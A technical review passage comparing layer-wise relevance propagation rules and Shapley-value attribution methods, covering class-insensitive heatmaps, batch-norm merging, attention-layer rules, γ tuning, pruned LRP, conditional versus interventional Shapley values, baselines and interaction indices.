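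LRP-αβ limits the noise from cancellation but can inflate a trivial negative contribution. For the earlier neuron with contributions of 5.1 and −5, LRP-0 gave relevances of 51 and −50. LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 gives 4.6 and −3.6, while LRP-αβ with α = 2 gives 2 and −1. If the negative contribution were only −0.01, LRP-γ would give it about −0.002, but LRP-αβ would still give it −1.

LRP-αβ also fails to conserve relevance at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign, as Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) point out in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. The second neuron of the small network has no negative contribution, so software usually drops the β term there. With α = 2, the neuron passes on a relevance of 2 instead of 1, and the map becomes (2, 1), which sums to 3 although the output is 2. Gibaru and Nyiri fix this by dividing all of such a neuron's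 relevance among the contributions it has, which gives the map (2, 0).

Their paper also derives the LRP rules from a single optimisation problem. It treats relevance as a flow that obeys the conservation principle. The forward pass supplies reference proportions for each neuron, and the solution is the flow whose proportions have the smallest relative entropy, a measure of mismatch, to that reference. The minimum is zero, so the flow's proportions match the reference exactly. Using signed contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, and using only positive contributions gives LRP-z+. Multiplying the positive contributions by 1 + γ gives LRP-γ by the same argument.

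This organises the rules usefully, but it doesn't show which reference is best, and Gibaru and Nyiri don't claim it does. Their new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, measures the mismatch connection by connection, which gives the conserving flow closest to the forward activations as a whole. They compared the rules on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and 3 dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the image changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the other maps by 0.06% to 0.11%.

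### How positive-only rules lose the class

One layer of LRP amounts to multiplying the relevances by a matrix. Each column contains the shares that one neuron passes down, and under LRP-z+ these shares are zero or positive and sum to 1. Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An explanation of class A starts with relevance (1, 0) and one of class B with (0, 1). One layer down, they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and after two layers (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52). The difference between the classes shrinks to a fifth of its size at each layer, so after five layers both maps are (0.500, 0.500) to three decimals. The product of many copies of $M$ is very close to a *rank-one* matrix, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector.

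Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1, LRP-0 gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5. If the neurons are also arranged symmetrically, the difference between the classes doubles in each layer, and after ten layers class A's map is (512.5, −511.5). This map is very easy to tell from class B's, but its two attributions are huge and nearly cancel, and the doubling also amplifies noise.

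Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that a product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under fairly mild conditions. The matrices must converge to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. In LRP, columns are orthogonal when two neurons draw on entirely separate inputs. Dense layers meet the conditions. A convolution that covers one location at a time doesn't mix locations, so the product converges separately at each one. Overlapping convolutions mix locations, but more slowly than dense layers do.

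They then ran three tests with 200 validation images on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an image-similarity score that is 1 for identical maps. Methods that converge towards rank one scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the LRP-z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 had an absolute difference of 0.000371 after rescaling.

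Another test randomized the network's weights layer by layer, from the last layer down. The maps of the converging methods stayed almost the same even after some convolutional layers were randomized. The remaining test left the weights unchanged and sent two random relevance vectors backwards from the same layer. If the vectors end up pointing in the same direction, the layers above can no longer affect the pattern. Their cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for LRP-z+ and for LRP-αβ with α = 2, but not for LRP-0. Even in the six-layer network, the median for LRP-z+ was above 0.999999.

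DeepLIFT, a backpropagation method that explains the difference from a reference input, was the only modified method that didn't converge. Its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is good evidence for their explanation, since they changed only the part they thought prevented convergence.

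### The dispute over randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) by showing that uninformative maps easily pass the randomisation test. A method that returned fresh random noise would do well, because its maps would always change. The researchers also argued that maps should stay partly the same, because randomising the upper layers doesn't change the activations below. A channel with an activation of 100 among others near 1 will probably also dominate the output under random weights, so a correct map of the randomised network would still highlight it.

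These are strong objections to ranking methods by the randomisation test, but they don't affect the theorem or the comparison between classes, in which the network stays the same.

A different objection is that LRP does well on some benchmarks. *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Arras and colleagues on CLEVR-XAI, a set of artificial scenes with questions about the objects in them. Arras and colleagues could not confirm the insensitivity and found LRP among the best methods.

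Later measurements on CLEVR-XAI suggest that both sides can be right. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues used a version of LRP with positive-only rules in almost every layer. Between 75% and 86% of the relevance fell on the objects needed for the answer, but the maps for two different answers had a similarity of 0.98 to 1.00. The question is an input and changes the activations, so the map can probably follow the question without depending on which answer score it explains.

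Maps that ignore the class are therefore useful for finding the object, but they don't show why the network chose one class over another. Sixt and colleagues note that standard image datasets hide this problem because most pictures contain a single object. They also accept that the problem may not matter for tasks such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and little evidence supports the opposite class.

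### Different rules for different layers

A common remedy is to use a signed rule such as LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers near the output and a positive rule in the convolutional layers below. The signed layers separate the classes before the positive ones start to blend them. In the two-neuron example, the difference between the classes is 0.016 after a top layer with shares of 1.5 and −0.5 followed by three layers of $M$, compared with 0.0016 after four layers of $M$.

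Pahde and colleagues found the benefit on ImageNet when they compared Excitation Backprop, which amounts to using LRP-z+ in every layer, with a preset that uses LRP-ε in dense layers and LRP-z+ in convolutional ones. They measured faithfulness as the average drop in the output as they blurred out the highest-ranked regions.

| Network | Similarity between classes: positive only | Mixed | Faithfulness: positive only | Mixed |
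|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The large gain in class specificity comes with only a small gain in faithfulness. Sixt and colleagues had already found that mixed rules have limits. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed the mixed-rule maps, but mostly in how bright each coarse area was. The fine structure within each area stayed the same because the positive layers had converged by then. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, mixing rules did not solve the problem.

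Pahde and colleagues also varied γ separately in four parts of a VGG-13 network: the first three convolutional layers, the next four, the last three and the classification head. They tested six values in each part, with and without merged normalisation layers, for a total of 2,592 configurations. The γ in the first three layers most affected how stable the maps were under small changes to the image, and high values there seemed to help on every measure. The γ in the classification head most affected class specificity. These results support the usual practice of using signed rules near the output and positive ones near the input.

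### Merging batch normalisation

LRP depends on how a network is wired, and batch normalisation is a common source of trouble. Once training is over, a batch-normalisation layer just multiplies its input by a constant and adds another. It can therefore merge with the linear layer before it, without any change to the network's output. If the layer computes $w^\top x + b$ and the normalisation has scale $s$, shift $t$, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ (plus a small constant $\epsilon$), the merged layer has

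$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}\,(b - \mu) + t .$$

Researchers call this step canonization, and it can change which input receives the relevance. Suppose a linear layer computes $x_1 - 3x_2$, followed by a normalisation that multiplies by −1 and a ReLU. At (1, 1) the output is 2, and only $x_2$ contributes positively to it. If the software passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged, LRP-z+ returns the map (2, 0), because $x_1$ has the only positive weight in the linear layer. After the normalisation is merged into the linear layer, the weights are −1 and 3 and the map is (0, 2).

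DenseNet needs an extra step because its normalisation layers come before a ReLU rather than directly next to a linear layer. Pahde and colleagues replace the ReLU with a version that has a shifted threshold, so the normalisation can move past it and merge with the following convolution. Using a preset based on LRP-αβ with α = 2, they compare the sparseness and sensitivity of maps before and after merging. They measure sparseness with the Gini coefficient, and sensitivity as the average change in the map when the image changes slightly (lower sensitivity is better).

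| Network | Sparseness: before | After | Faithfulness: before | After | Sensitivity: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, merging made the maps much sparser with little effect on faithfulness. DenseNet-121 improved most. Before merging, many of its maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that didn't reflect the network's behaviour. The network's wiring, rather than anything it had learned, made these maps too sparse. EfficientNet-B0 became less faithful with this preset, but more faithful with the LRP-ε and LRP-z+ preset (0.28 to 0.30).

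### Rules for attention layers

Transformers contain operations that the standard rules don't cover. An attention layer computes a weighted sum in which both the weights and the values depend on the input. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for these steps in *AttnLRP*.

For a product of an attention weight and a value, gradient × input would give each factor the whole product and count it twice. AttnLRP gives each factor half, as the Shapley value does for $x_1 x_2$ with a zero baseline. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$ that carry relevances $R'_i$, the rule is

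$$R_i = x_i \Bigl( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Bigr),$$

which is gradient × input applied to the softmax, and a constant term absorbs the rest of the relevance. Normalisation layers pass relevance through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues reported higher faithfulness than earlier methods on vision transformers and on language models such as LLaMA 2 and Mixtral 8x7B.

### Choosing γ

Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, calculated how much γ can reduce noise. For a neuron, let $c$ be the sum of its negative contributions divided by the sum of its positive ones, ignoring sign. If the largest such ratio in layer $l$ is $c^{(l)}$, the total absolute attribution is at most

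$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} \left( 1 + \frac{2c^{(l)}}{1 - c^{(l)} + \gamma} \right)$$

times the total absolute relevance at the output. With ten layers and $c = 0.5$ in each, this limit is 59,049 at γ = 0, about 4,800 at γ = 0.25 and about 165 at γ = 1. Real maps stay far below the limit unless the worst neurons in successive layers line up, but it does show why a modest γ can have a large effect in a deep network.

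To measure what γ costs, Maeß and colleagues put the maps for all the classes of one image side by side in a matrix, each scaled to sum to 1. They then computed its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. A small largest value $\sigma_1$ means that the maps are stable. A large overall size of the singular values, $\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$, means that maps can differ between classes, which they call sensitivity. (This is sensitivity to the class, so here more is better.) Their combined score is

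$$\text{SSM} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}}{\sigma_1}.$$

The score equals 1 for a matrix of rank one, and both two-neuron examples are close to that after ten layers. The positive matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.0000001, and the signed one has values of 1,024 and 1. The score therefore falls both when the classes blend and when one noisy pattern dominates, so an intermediate γ can score highest.

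Maeß and colleagues tested 100 images each from ImageNet, with VGG-16, and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an 11-layer network they had made deep on purpose. On both, the score was highest at γ = 0.04. At γ = 0.005 the maps looked noisy, and at γ = 0.3 they were smooth but less specific to the class. However, other measures favoured larger values:

| Measure | Best γ on ImageNet | Best γ on MNIST |
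|---|---|---|
| Stability and sensitivity combined | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Drop in output after removing the top 5% of pixels | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.30 | 0.10 |

So 0.04 is best only by the combined score, and treating it as a general default would be a mistake. Even at that setting, the score on ImageNet was 1.24, out of a maximum of about 31.6 for 1,000 classes. A single pattern accounted for roughly 65% of the squared singular values, so the maps for different classes had much in common.

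The effect of γ on how spread out a map is, measured by entropy, differed between the networks. Entropy rose steadily with γ in the two-feature network, but in the image networks it was lowest at an intermediate value, because a small γ removes scattered noise while a large one spreads relevance over too many pixels.

On MNIST, the best LRP-γ maps scored 3.53 on pixel removal (lower is better), and maps of Shapley values estimated by sampling scored 3.49. With a well-chosen γ, LRP was nearly as good on this small task and took much less computation, because it needs only one backward pass for each map.

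### Automated rule search

If the best setting depends on the layer, an algorithm can search for one value per layer. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which samples many sets of parameters, scores them and shifts its next samples towards the better ones. The paper tuned a separate α or ε for each layer of VGG-16. The search used 64 ImageNet images, 100 candidates per round and up to 300 rounds. Each run optimised one measure, either faithfulness, sparseness or stability.

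Tuned LRP-αβ reached a sparseness of 0.67, compared with 0.49 for LRP-0, and its average change under small perturbations was 0.27 instead of 1.16. These numbers need caution because some of the reported values conflict with the paper's own definitions. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but reports 1.46 for tuned LRP-αβ. The sparseness values are below 1, which the printed formula cannot produce. Tuned LRP-ε also had lower faithfulness (0.058) than plain LRP-0 (0.086), even though the search allowed ε small enough to make the two rules practically the same.

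Tuning LRP-αβ for sparseness produced maps that outline objects, with strong positive and negative relevance along the edges, while tuning it for faithfulness or stability produced maps with broad regions of relevance. Zhang and colleagues suggest the outlines show that the network recognises objects by their contours. But the outlines could just as well come from the search for sparse maps, because the network was the same in every run and only the objective changed. A map tuned for one measure therefore needs testing with a measure that the tuning did not use.

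### Pruned LRP

Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues developed a more direct way to get sparse maps, pruned LRP, which removes weak relevance at each layer on the way down. They had genome sequences in mind, where a reader can't tell signal from noise by eye as in a photograph. The procedure at each layer is as follows:

1. Run the normal LRP rule to get a preliminary relevance for every neuron in the layer below.
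2. Rank the positive relevances by size, and do the same for the negative ones.
3. Starting with the smallest, set relevances to zero until they account for a chosen proportion $p$ of the total.
4. Give the removed relevance to the neurons that remain, and continue to the next layer.

PLRP does not prune the input layer, because that would only hide weak pixels in the finished map. Suppose five neurons have relevances of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and $p$ = 0.2. The three smallest add up to 2, which is 20% of the total, so PLRP sets them to zero. The simpler version, PLRP-λ, then multiplies the other two by 1.25, giving 6.25 and 3.75. PLRP-M instead sets the removed neurons' activations to zero and applies the LRP rule again, so the relevance follows the remaining connections. Unlike scaling, this can turn a neuron's relevance from positive to negative.

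Users can set a minimum *sparsity gain*, the increase in sparsity per unit of relevance removed, instead of fixing $p$ in advance. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues suggest 1 as a natural threshold. If sparsity means the proportion of neurons at zero, removing any one neuron in the example adds 0.2 to it. Removing the neuron with relevance 1 removes 10% of the total relevance, a gain of 2. Removing the one with relevance 3 would remove 30%, a gain of only 0.67, so pruning stops before that neuron. With this measure of sparsity, a threshold of 1 removes every neuron whose relevance is below average.

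The experiments used VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 3,900 ImageNet images and on ECSSD, a dataset with exact object outlines, with $p$ from 0 to 0.95. The Gini coefficient rose steeply even for $p$ below 0.2, and more of the relevance fell on the object. At high values of $p$, the share of relevance on the object fell again because pruning began to remove parts of the object too. On artificial genome sequences with planted patterns, the method kept weak relevance on the patterns while removing stronger relevance elsewhere, which a simple cut-off on the finished map could not have done.

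Faithfulness was slightly lower than for ordinary LRP, except with PLRP-M at $p$ below 0.3. At $p$ = 0.15, removing the highest-ranked features reduced the output about as quickly as with ordinary LRP, and the difference came from features further down the ranking. Pruned maps are therefore good at showing the most important features but too sparse for judging the weaker ones. The scaling also makes the relevance values harder to interpret. In the example, the LRP rule assigned only 5 to the neuron with relevance 6.25, and the other 1.25 came from neurons that the map no longer shows.

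## How Shapley values divide credit among many features

Shapley values don't use gradients or depend on how a network is wired, so they avoid two of the main problems with LRP maps. Shapley maps can still be very even or very sparse, including when the values are exact and have none of the sampling error that most SHAP software adds.

### Why AND and OR get the same map

An AND model and an OR model each have $k$ features that are either on (1) or off (0). The AND model outputs 1 only if every feature is on, and the OR model outputs 1 if at least one is. The input being explained has every feature on, and the baseline has them all off. Each model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so its attributions sum to 1.

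When the features are switched on in a random order, the AND model's output stays at 0 until the last feature, which gets all the credit in that order. The OR model's output jumps to 1 with the first feature, and the others add nothing. Every feature has a 1 in $k$ chance of coming last and the same chance of coming first, so its Shapley value is $1/k$ in both models. That is 0.5 with two features and 0.01 with a hundred.

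| Function of 100 features | Shapley value of each | Effect of switching one off at the input | Effect of switching one on at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0.01 | 0 | +1 |
| Average | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The value 0.01 describes what a single feature does only for the average. In the AND model, a feature with this value is not negligible, because switching it off cancels the prediction. In the OR model, switching off any 99 features leaves the prediction unchanged.

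*Harsanyi dividends* show why such different functions get the same map. The dividend of a set is what its features add together beyond what its smaller subsets already add. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) gives the formula, which in terms of the value function $v$ is

$$H(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set, as *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) explains:

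$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{H(S)}{|S|}.$$

An AND of three features has a single dividend of 1, for the whole set, so each feature gets 1/3. An OR of three features has dividends of 1 for each feature, −1 for each pair and 1 for the trio, so each feature gets $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13$, which is also 1/3. With a hundred features, the AND has one nonzero dividend and the OR has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, but their attribution maps are still identical, with 1/100 for each feature.

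Equal splitting also ignores how large each feature is. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a product of $d$ independent features that each average zero. If any feature is missing, the expected product is zero, so every feature gets $f(x)/d$ regardless of its own value. At (10, 0.1, 1), each gets 1/3. Kumar and colleagues consider this uninformative. The equal split is partly defensible, since doubling any feature doubles the output. But adding 0.1 to the feature at 0.1 also doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the feature at 10 raises it by only 1%. The equal attributions don't show this difference.

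A different rule can give a sparse map for a similar function. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (5, 1) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, gives all the credit to $x_2$. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both features are present. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which its own formula doesn't produce.)

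*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) object that Shapley values can be nonzero for logically irrelevant features. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary members. Suppose two independent features are each on half the time, and a model outputs 1 unless $x_1$ is off and $x_2$ is on. At (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output and $x_2$ alone does not, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is −0.125, the average of its effects in the two possible orders. Learning that $x_2$ is on before knowing $x_1$ lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5, while learning it after $x_1$ changes nothing.

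*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones, and that this can happen with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that a relevant feature can get exactly zero. By this standard, exact maps can include too many features or too few. The value of −0.125 still correctly describes average outputs, so these results mainly count against using Shapley values to find which features guarantee a prediction.

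### Additive functions

In an additive function, adding features does not change the attributions of the existing ones. For $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the attributions are 3 and 2. If we add 98 more features, each with a coefficient of 0.1 and a value of 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ still get 3 and 2.

Their shares of the map do change. The share of $x_1$ falls from 60% to 20%, because the 98 weak features together contribute 9.8. Entropy and the other concentration measures use shares, so they indicate a more spread-out map even though the attribution of $x_1$ is the same. In an AND model, by contrast, each added condition reduces the attributions themselves. Comparing the raw attributions as well as the rescaled heatmaps, before and after adding features, distinguishes the two cases.

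### Credit for a copied feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a model that reads only $x_1$, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, with data in which $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Both features are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. At (1, 1) the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between the two features.

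The interventional version gives all 0.5 to $x_1$ and nothing to the copy, because the model doesn't use the copy. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, because each one's value determines the other's.

Conditional Shapley values divide credit as if the model were an OR of the copies, because knowing any one copy determines the prediction. If the data contain 99 copies of $x_1$, each of the 100 features gets 0.005, including the only one the model uses. Correlation in a dataset can therefore flatten a conditional map without any change to the model.

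Weaker correlation has a smaller effect. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, study the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that average zero. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with correlation $\rho$, their conditional attributions are $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. At $\rho = 0.5$ these are 2.25 and 2.75, and both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

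The definition of the conditional expectation can make attributions even more uniform. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a version that averages only over training examples that match the known values exactly. If every value in the input is unique, as often happens with continuous measurements, the first feature in any order gets all the credit, so all features get equal attributions whatever the model computes. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten features. The conditional version also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten attributions identical. Averaging over close matches reduces the problem but requires choosing how close a match must be.

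Copies can also change the attributions of other features. Kumar and colleagues start with a model that uses features A and B, then add a feature C that always equals B. The table shows the results of their formulas for an AND and an OR of A and B, which are independent and each on half the time.

| Conditional attributions with all features on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, without C | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
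| AND, with C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| OR, without C | 0.125 | 0.125 | – |
| OR, with C | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Adding the copy raises A's attribution in one model and lowers it in the other, although it gives neither model new information. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive attribute and C is a permitted attribute that matches it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model can produce different numbers.

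### True to the model or true to the data

It makes sense to give the copy no credit when asking what the model computes, and half the credit when asking which measurements carry information about the model's output. The dispute is about which should be the default.

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version with a causal argument. They distinguish a real property of an object from the number entered into the algorithm. A person's height and weight may affect each other, but typing a different height into a program doesn't change the weight field. The entered numbers cause the output, so to find the effect of one of them, we should hold it fixed and draw the others from their usual joint distribution. This requires no knowledge of how the real properties influence each other. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that the independence assumption in SHAP software, which was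 meant as an approximation, is correct by accident, and that more accurate conditional estimates would make the software worse.

Kumar and colleagues reject both conditional and interventional Shapley values. Conditional values are hard to estimate and depend on which features someone includes. Interventional values rely on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. If a dataset contains $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3$, drawing $x_3$ separately nearly always gives a value that isn't the product of the other two. Such inputs never appear in training, so the model's outputs for them may have little to do with what it learned.

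This can make interventional maps very noisy. For example, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = 101x_1 - 100x_2$ agree on every case that occurs in data where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives (0.5, 0) for $f$ and (50.5, −50) for $g$, while conditional SHAP gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. Kumar and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the attributions look fair.

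The large attributions for $g$ aren't wrong, though, because if one of the two measurements fails, $g$ will make enormous errors and $f$ won't. An engineer would want to know that, and the conditional map doesn't show it.

Chen and colleagues replied to Kumar and colleagues that neither version is right in general, and compared them on tasks that should each suit one version. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by each version's Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the other. This is weak evidence because the result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model, the interventional attribution is exactly the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average.

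In their more informative genetic experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 true genes than interventional ones because they also gave credit to genes the Lasso had dropped.

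But Chen and colleagues got similar results from interventional attributions by switching to an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, while computing the conditional attributions took six hours. So an interventional map can be sparse partly because of how the model was trained. If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ make the same predictions but have different interventional attributions.

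The disagreement is clearest for a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that someone checking for discrimination will see a nonzero conditional attribution for a forbidden feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues see the same attribution as a way to detect that a model relies on substitutes for the forbidden feature. Both are right about what the attribution can do, but it can't show by itself which situation applies.

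Some researchers use causal knowledge to avoid the choice. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is copied from the other, the original gets all the credit, even when the model reads only the copy. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to all of these versions in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. When $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the interventional version misses the influence of $x_1$ that passes through $x_2$. The conditional version gives $x_2$ credit that belongs to $x_1$, and the asymmetric version gives $x_1$ no credit for its interaction with $x_2$. Sun, Liu and colleagues instead assign credit to the links in a causal diagram, which requires knowing the diagram.

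Researchers haven't agreed on a default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, although much SHAP software computes the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey say every paper should name the version it used. That seems like the minimum, since readers otherwise can't tell whether an attribution means that the model uses a feature.

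### How the baseline can make a map sparse

If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, adding it never changes the output, so its Shapley value is zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets zero, regardless of the model. Suppose an image of a handwritten 3 has 784 pixels, of which 634 are black. At most 150 pixels can then receive any attribution. A classifier may tell the 3 from an 8 by the dark gaps on its left side, but those gaps get zero, so the attribution map is too sparse to show all the pixels the model uses.

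The AND model's attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If $m$ of the 100 features are off in the baseline, each of those $m$ features gets an attribution of $1/m$ and the others get 0. The same prediction can therefore have anywhere from one to 100 nonzero attributions. For the OR model, a baseline with any feature on produces an output of 1, so every attribution is zero.

A sparse map of this kind can be useful if the baseline is chosen deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that the baseline for a rejected loan applicant should match all the features the applicant can't change, such as age, so that the attributions fall only on things the applicant could do something about.

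A baseline can also create large attributions that cancel. The product $x_1 x_2$ equals 1 at (10, 0.1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 1), where the product is also 1, the features get 4.95 and −4.95.

Interventional SHAP averages the single-baseline maps over all baselines in the data. A black pixel that affects the output therefore gets a nonzero attribution if other images are lighter there, unless its attributions from different baselines cancel. Averaging usually makes maps denser. For the AND of 100 features, with random baselines in which half the features are off, each single-baseline map has about 50 nonzero attributions, but in the average all 100 features get 0.01.

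Averaging over a whole dataset also makes an input's attributions depend on how the model behaves far from that input. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that two piecewise linear models can be identical around an input and still have arbitrarily different SHAP attributions. The paper's method replaces missing features with values close to the input, then measures how much knowing each feature reduces the variance of the output. This makes the attributions local, but they no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. In a linear model, features with coefficients of 3 and −3 get the same attribution if they vary equally.

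### Interaction indices

To distinguish AND from OR, we need more than one number per feature. The *Shapley interaction index*, which *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* credits to Grabisch and Roubens (1999), scores pairs. It averages how much the effect of one feature changes when the other is present:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

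For two features, the index is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. A positive value means that the features complement each other, and a negative value means that they can replace each other. These scores don't sum to the output, but those of a newer variant, the *Shapley-Taylor index*, do. When limited to pairs, this variant gives each feature its effect when added alone to the baseline and divides the rest among the pairs.

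| Function of 100 features | Shapley value of each feature | Shapley interaction index of each pair | Shapley-Taylor: each feature | Shapley-Taylor: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| OR | 0.01 | −0.0101 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Both indices distinguish the three functions, but they don't show why two features can replace each other. In the example with $x_1$ and its copy, the conditional interaction index is −0.5 although the model contains no interaction. An OR in the model and redundancy in the data can therefore look alike. Comparing the conditional index with the interventional index, which is zero here, helps to tell them apart.

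The detail also makes the results harder to interpret. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far too many to read one by one. For an AND of all hundred features, the scores are tiny because a single interaction is spread over thousands of pairs.

Real models may need fewer terms than these counts suggest. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) measured Harsanyi dividends in trained networks and found that only a few subsets had large ones. Listing those subsets would be more informative than a table of all pairs. But this sparsity isn't guaranteed, as the OR model shows, and finding the large dividends among so many subsets is hard.

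### Grouping features

Treating several features as one player is a simpler way to shorten the list. Ten groups have only 1,024 subsets to evaluate, and a group of neighbouring pixels is often easier to interpret than one pixel. In the AND of 100 features, each of ten equal groups gets 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a single feature. The function is the same, and the shares are larger only because the same total credit is divided among fewer players.

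Grouping works particularly well for copied features. If B and its copy C form one group in the AND model above, the group and A each get 0.375, as B and A did before the copy was added. If $x_1$ and its copy form a group, the interventional and conditional versions both give the group 0.5. The two versions agree whenever the groups are independent, even if the features within each group are not. Groups of pixels in an image can be only roughly independent, because pixels on either side of a boundary between groups are still correlated.

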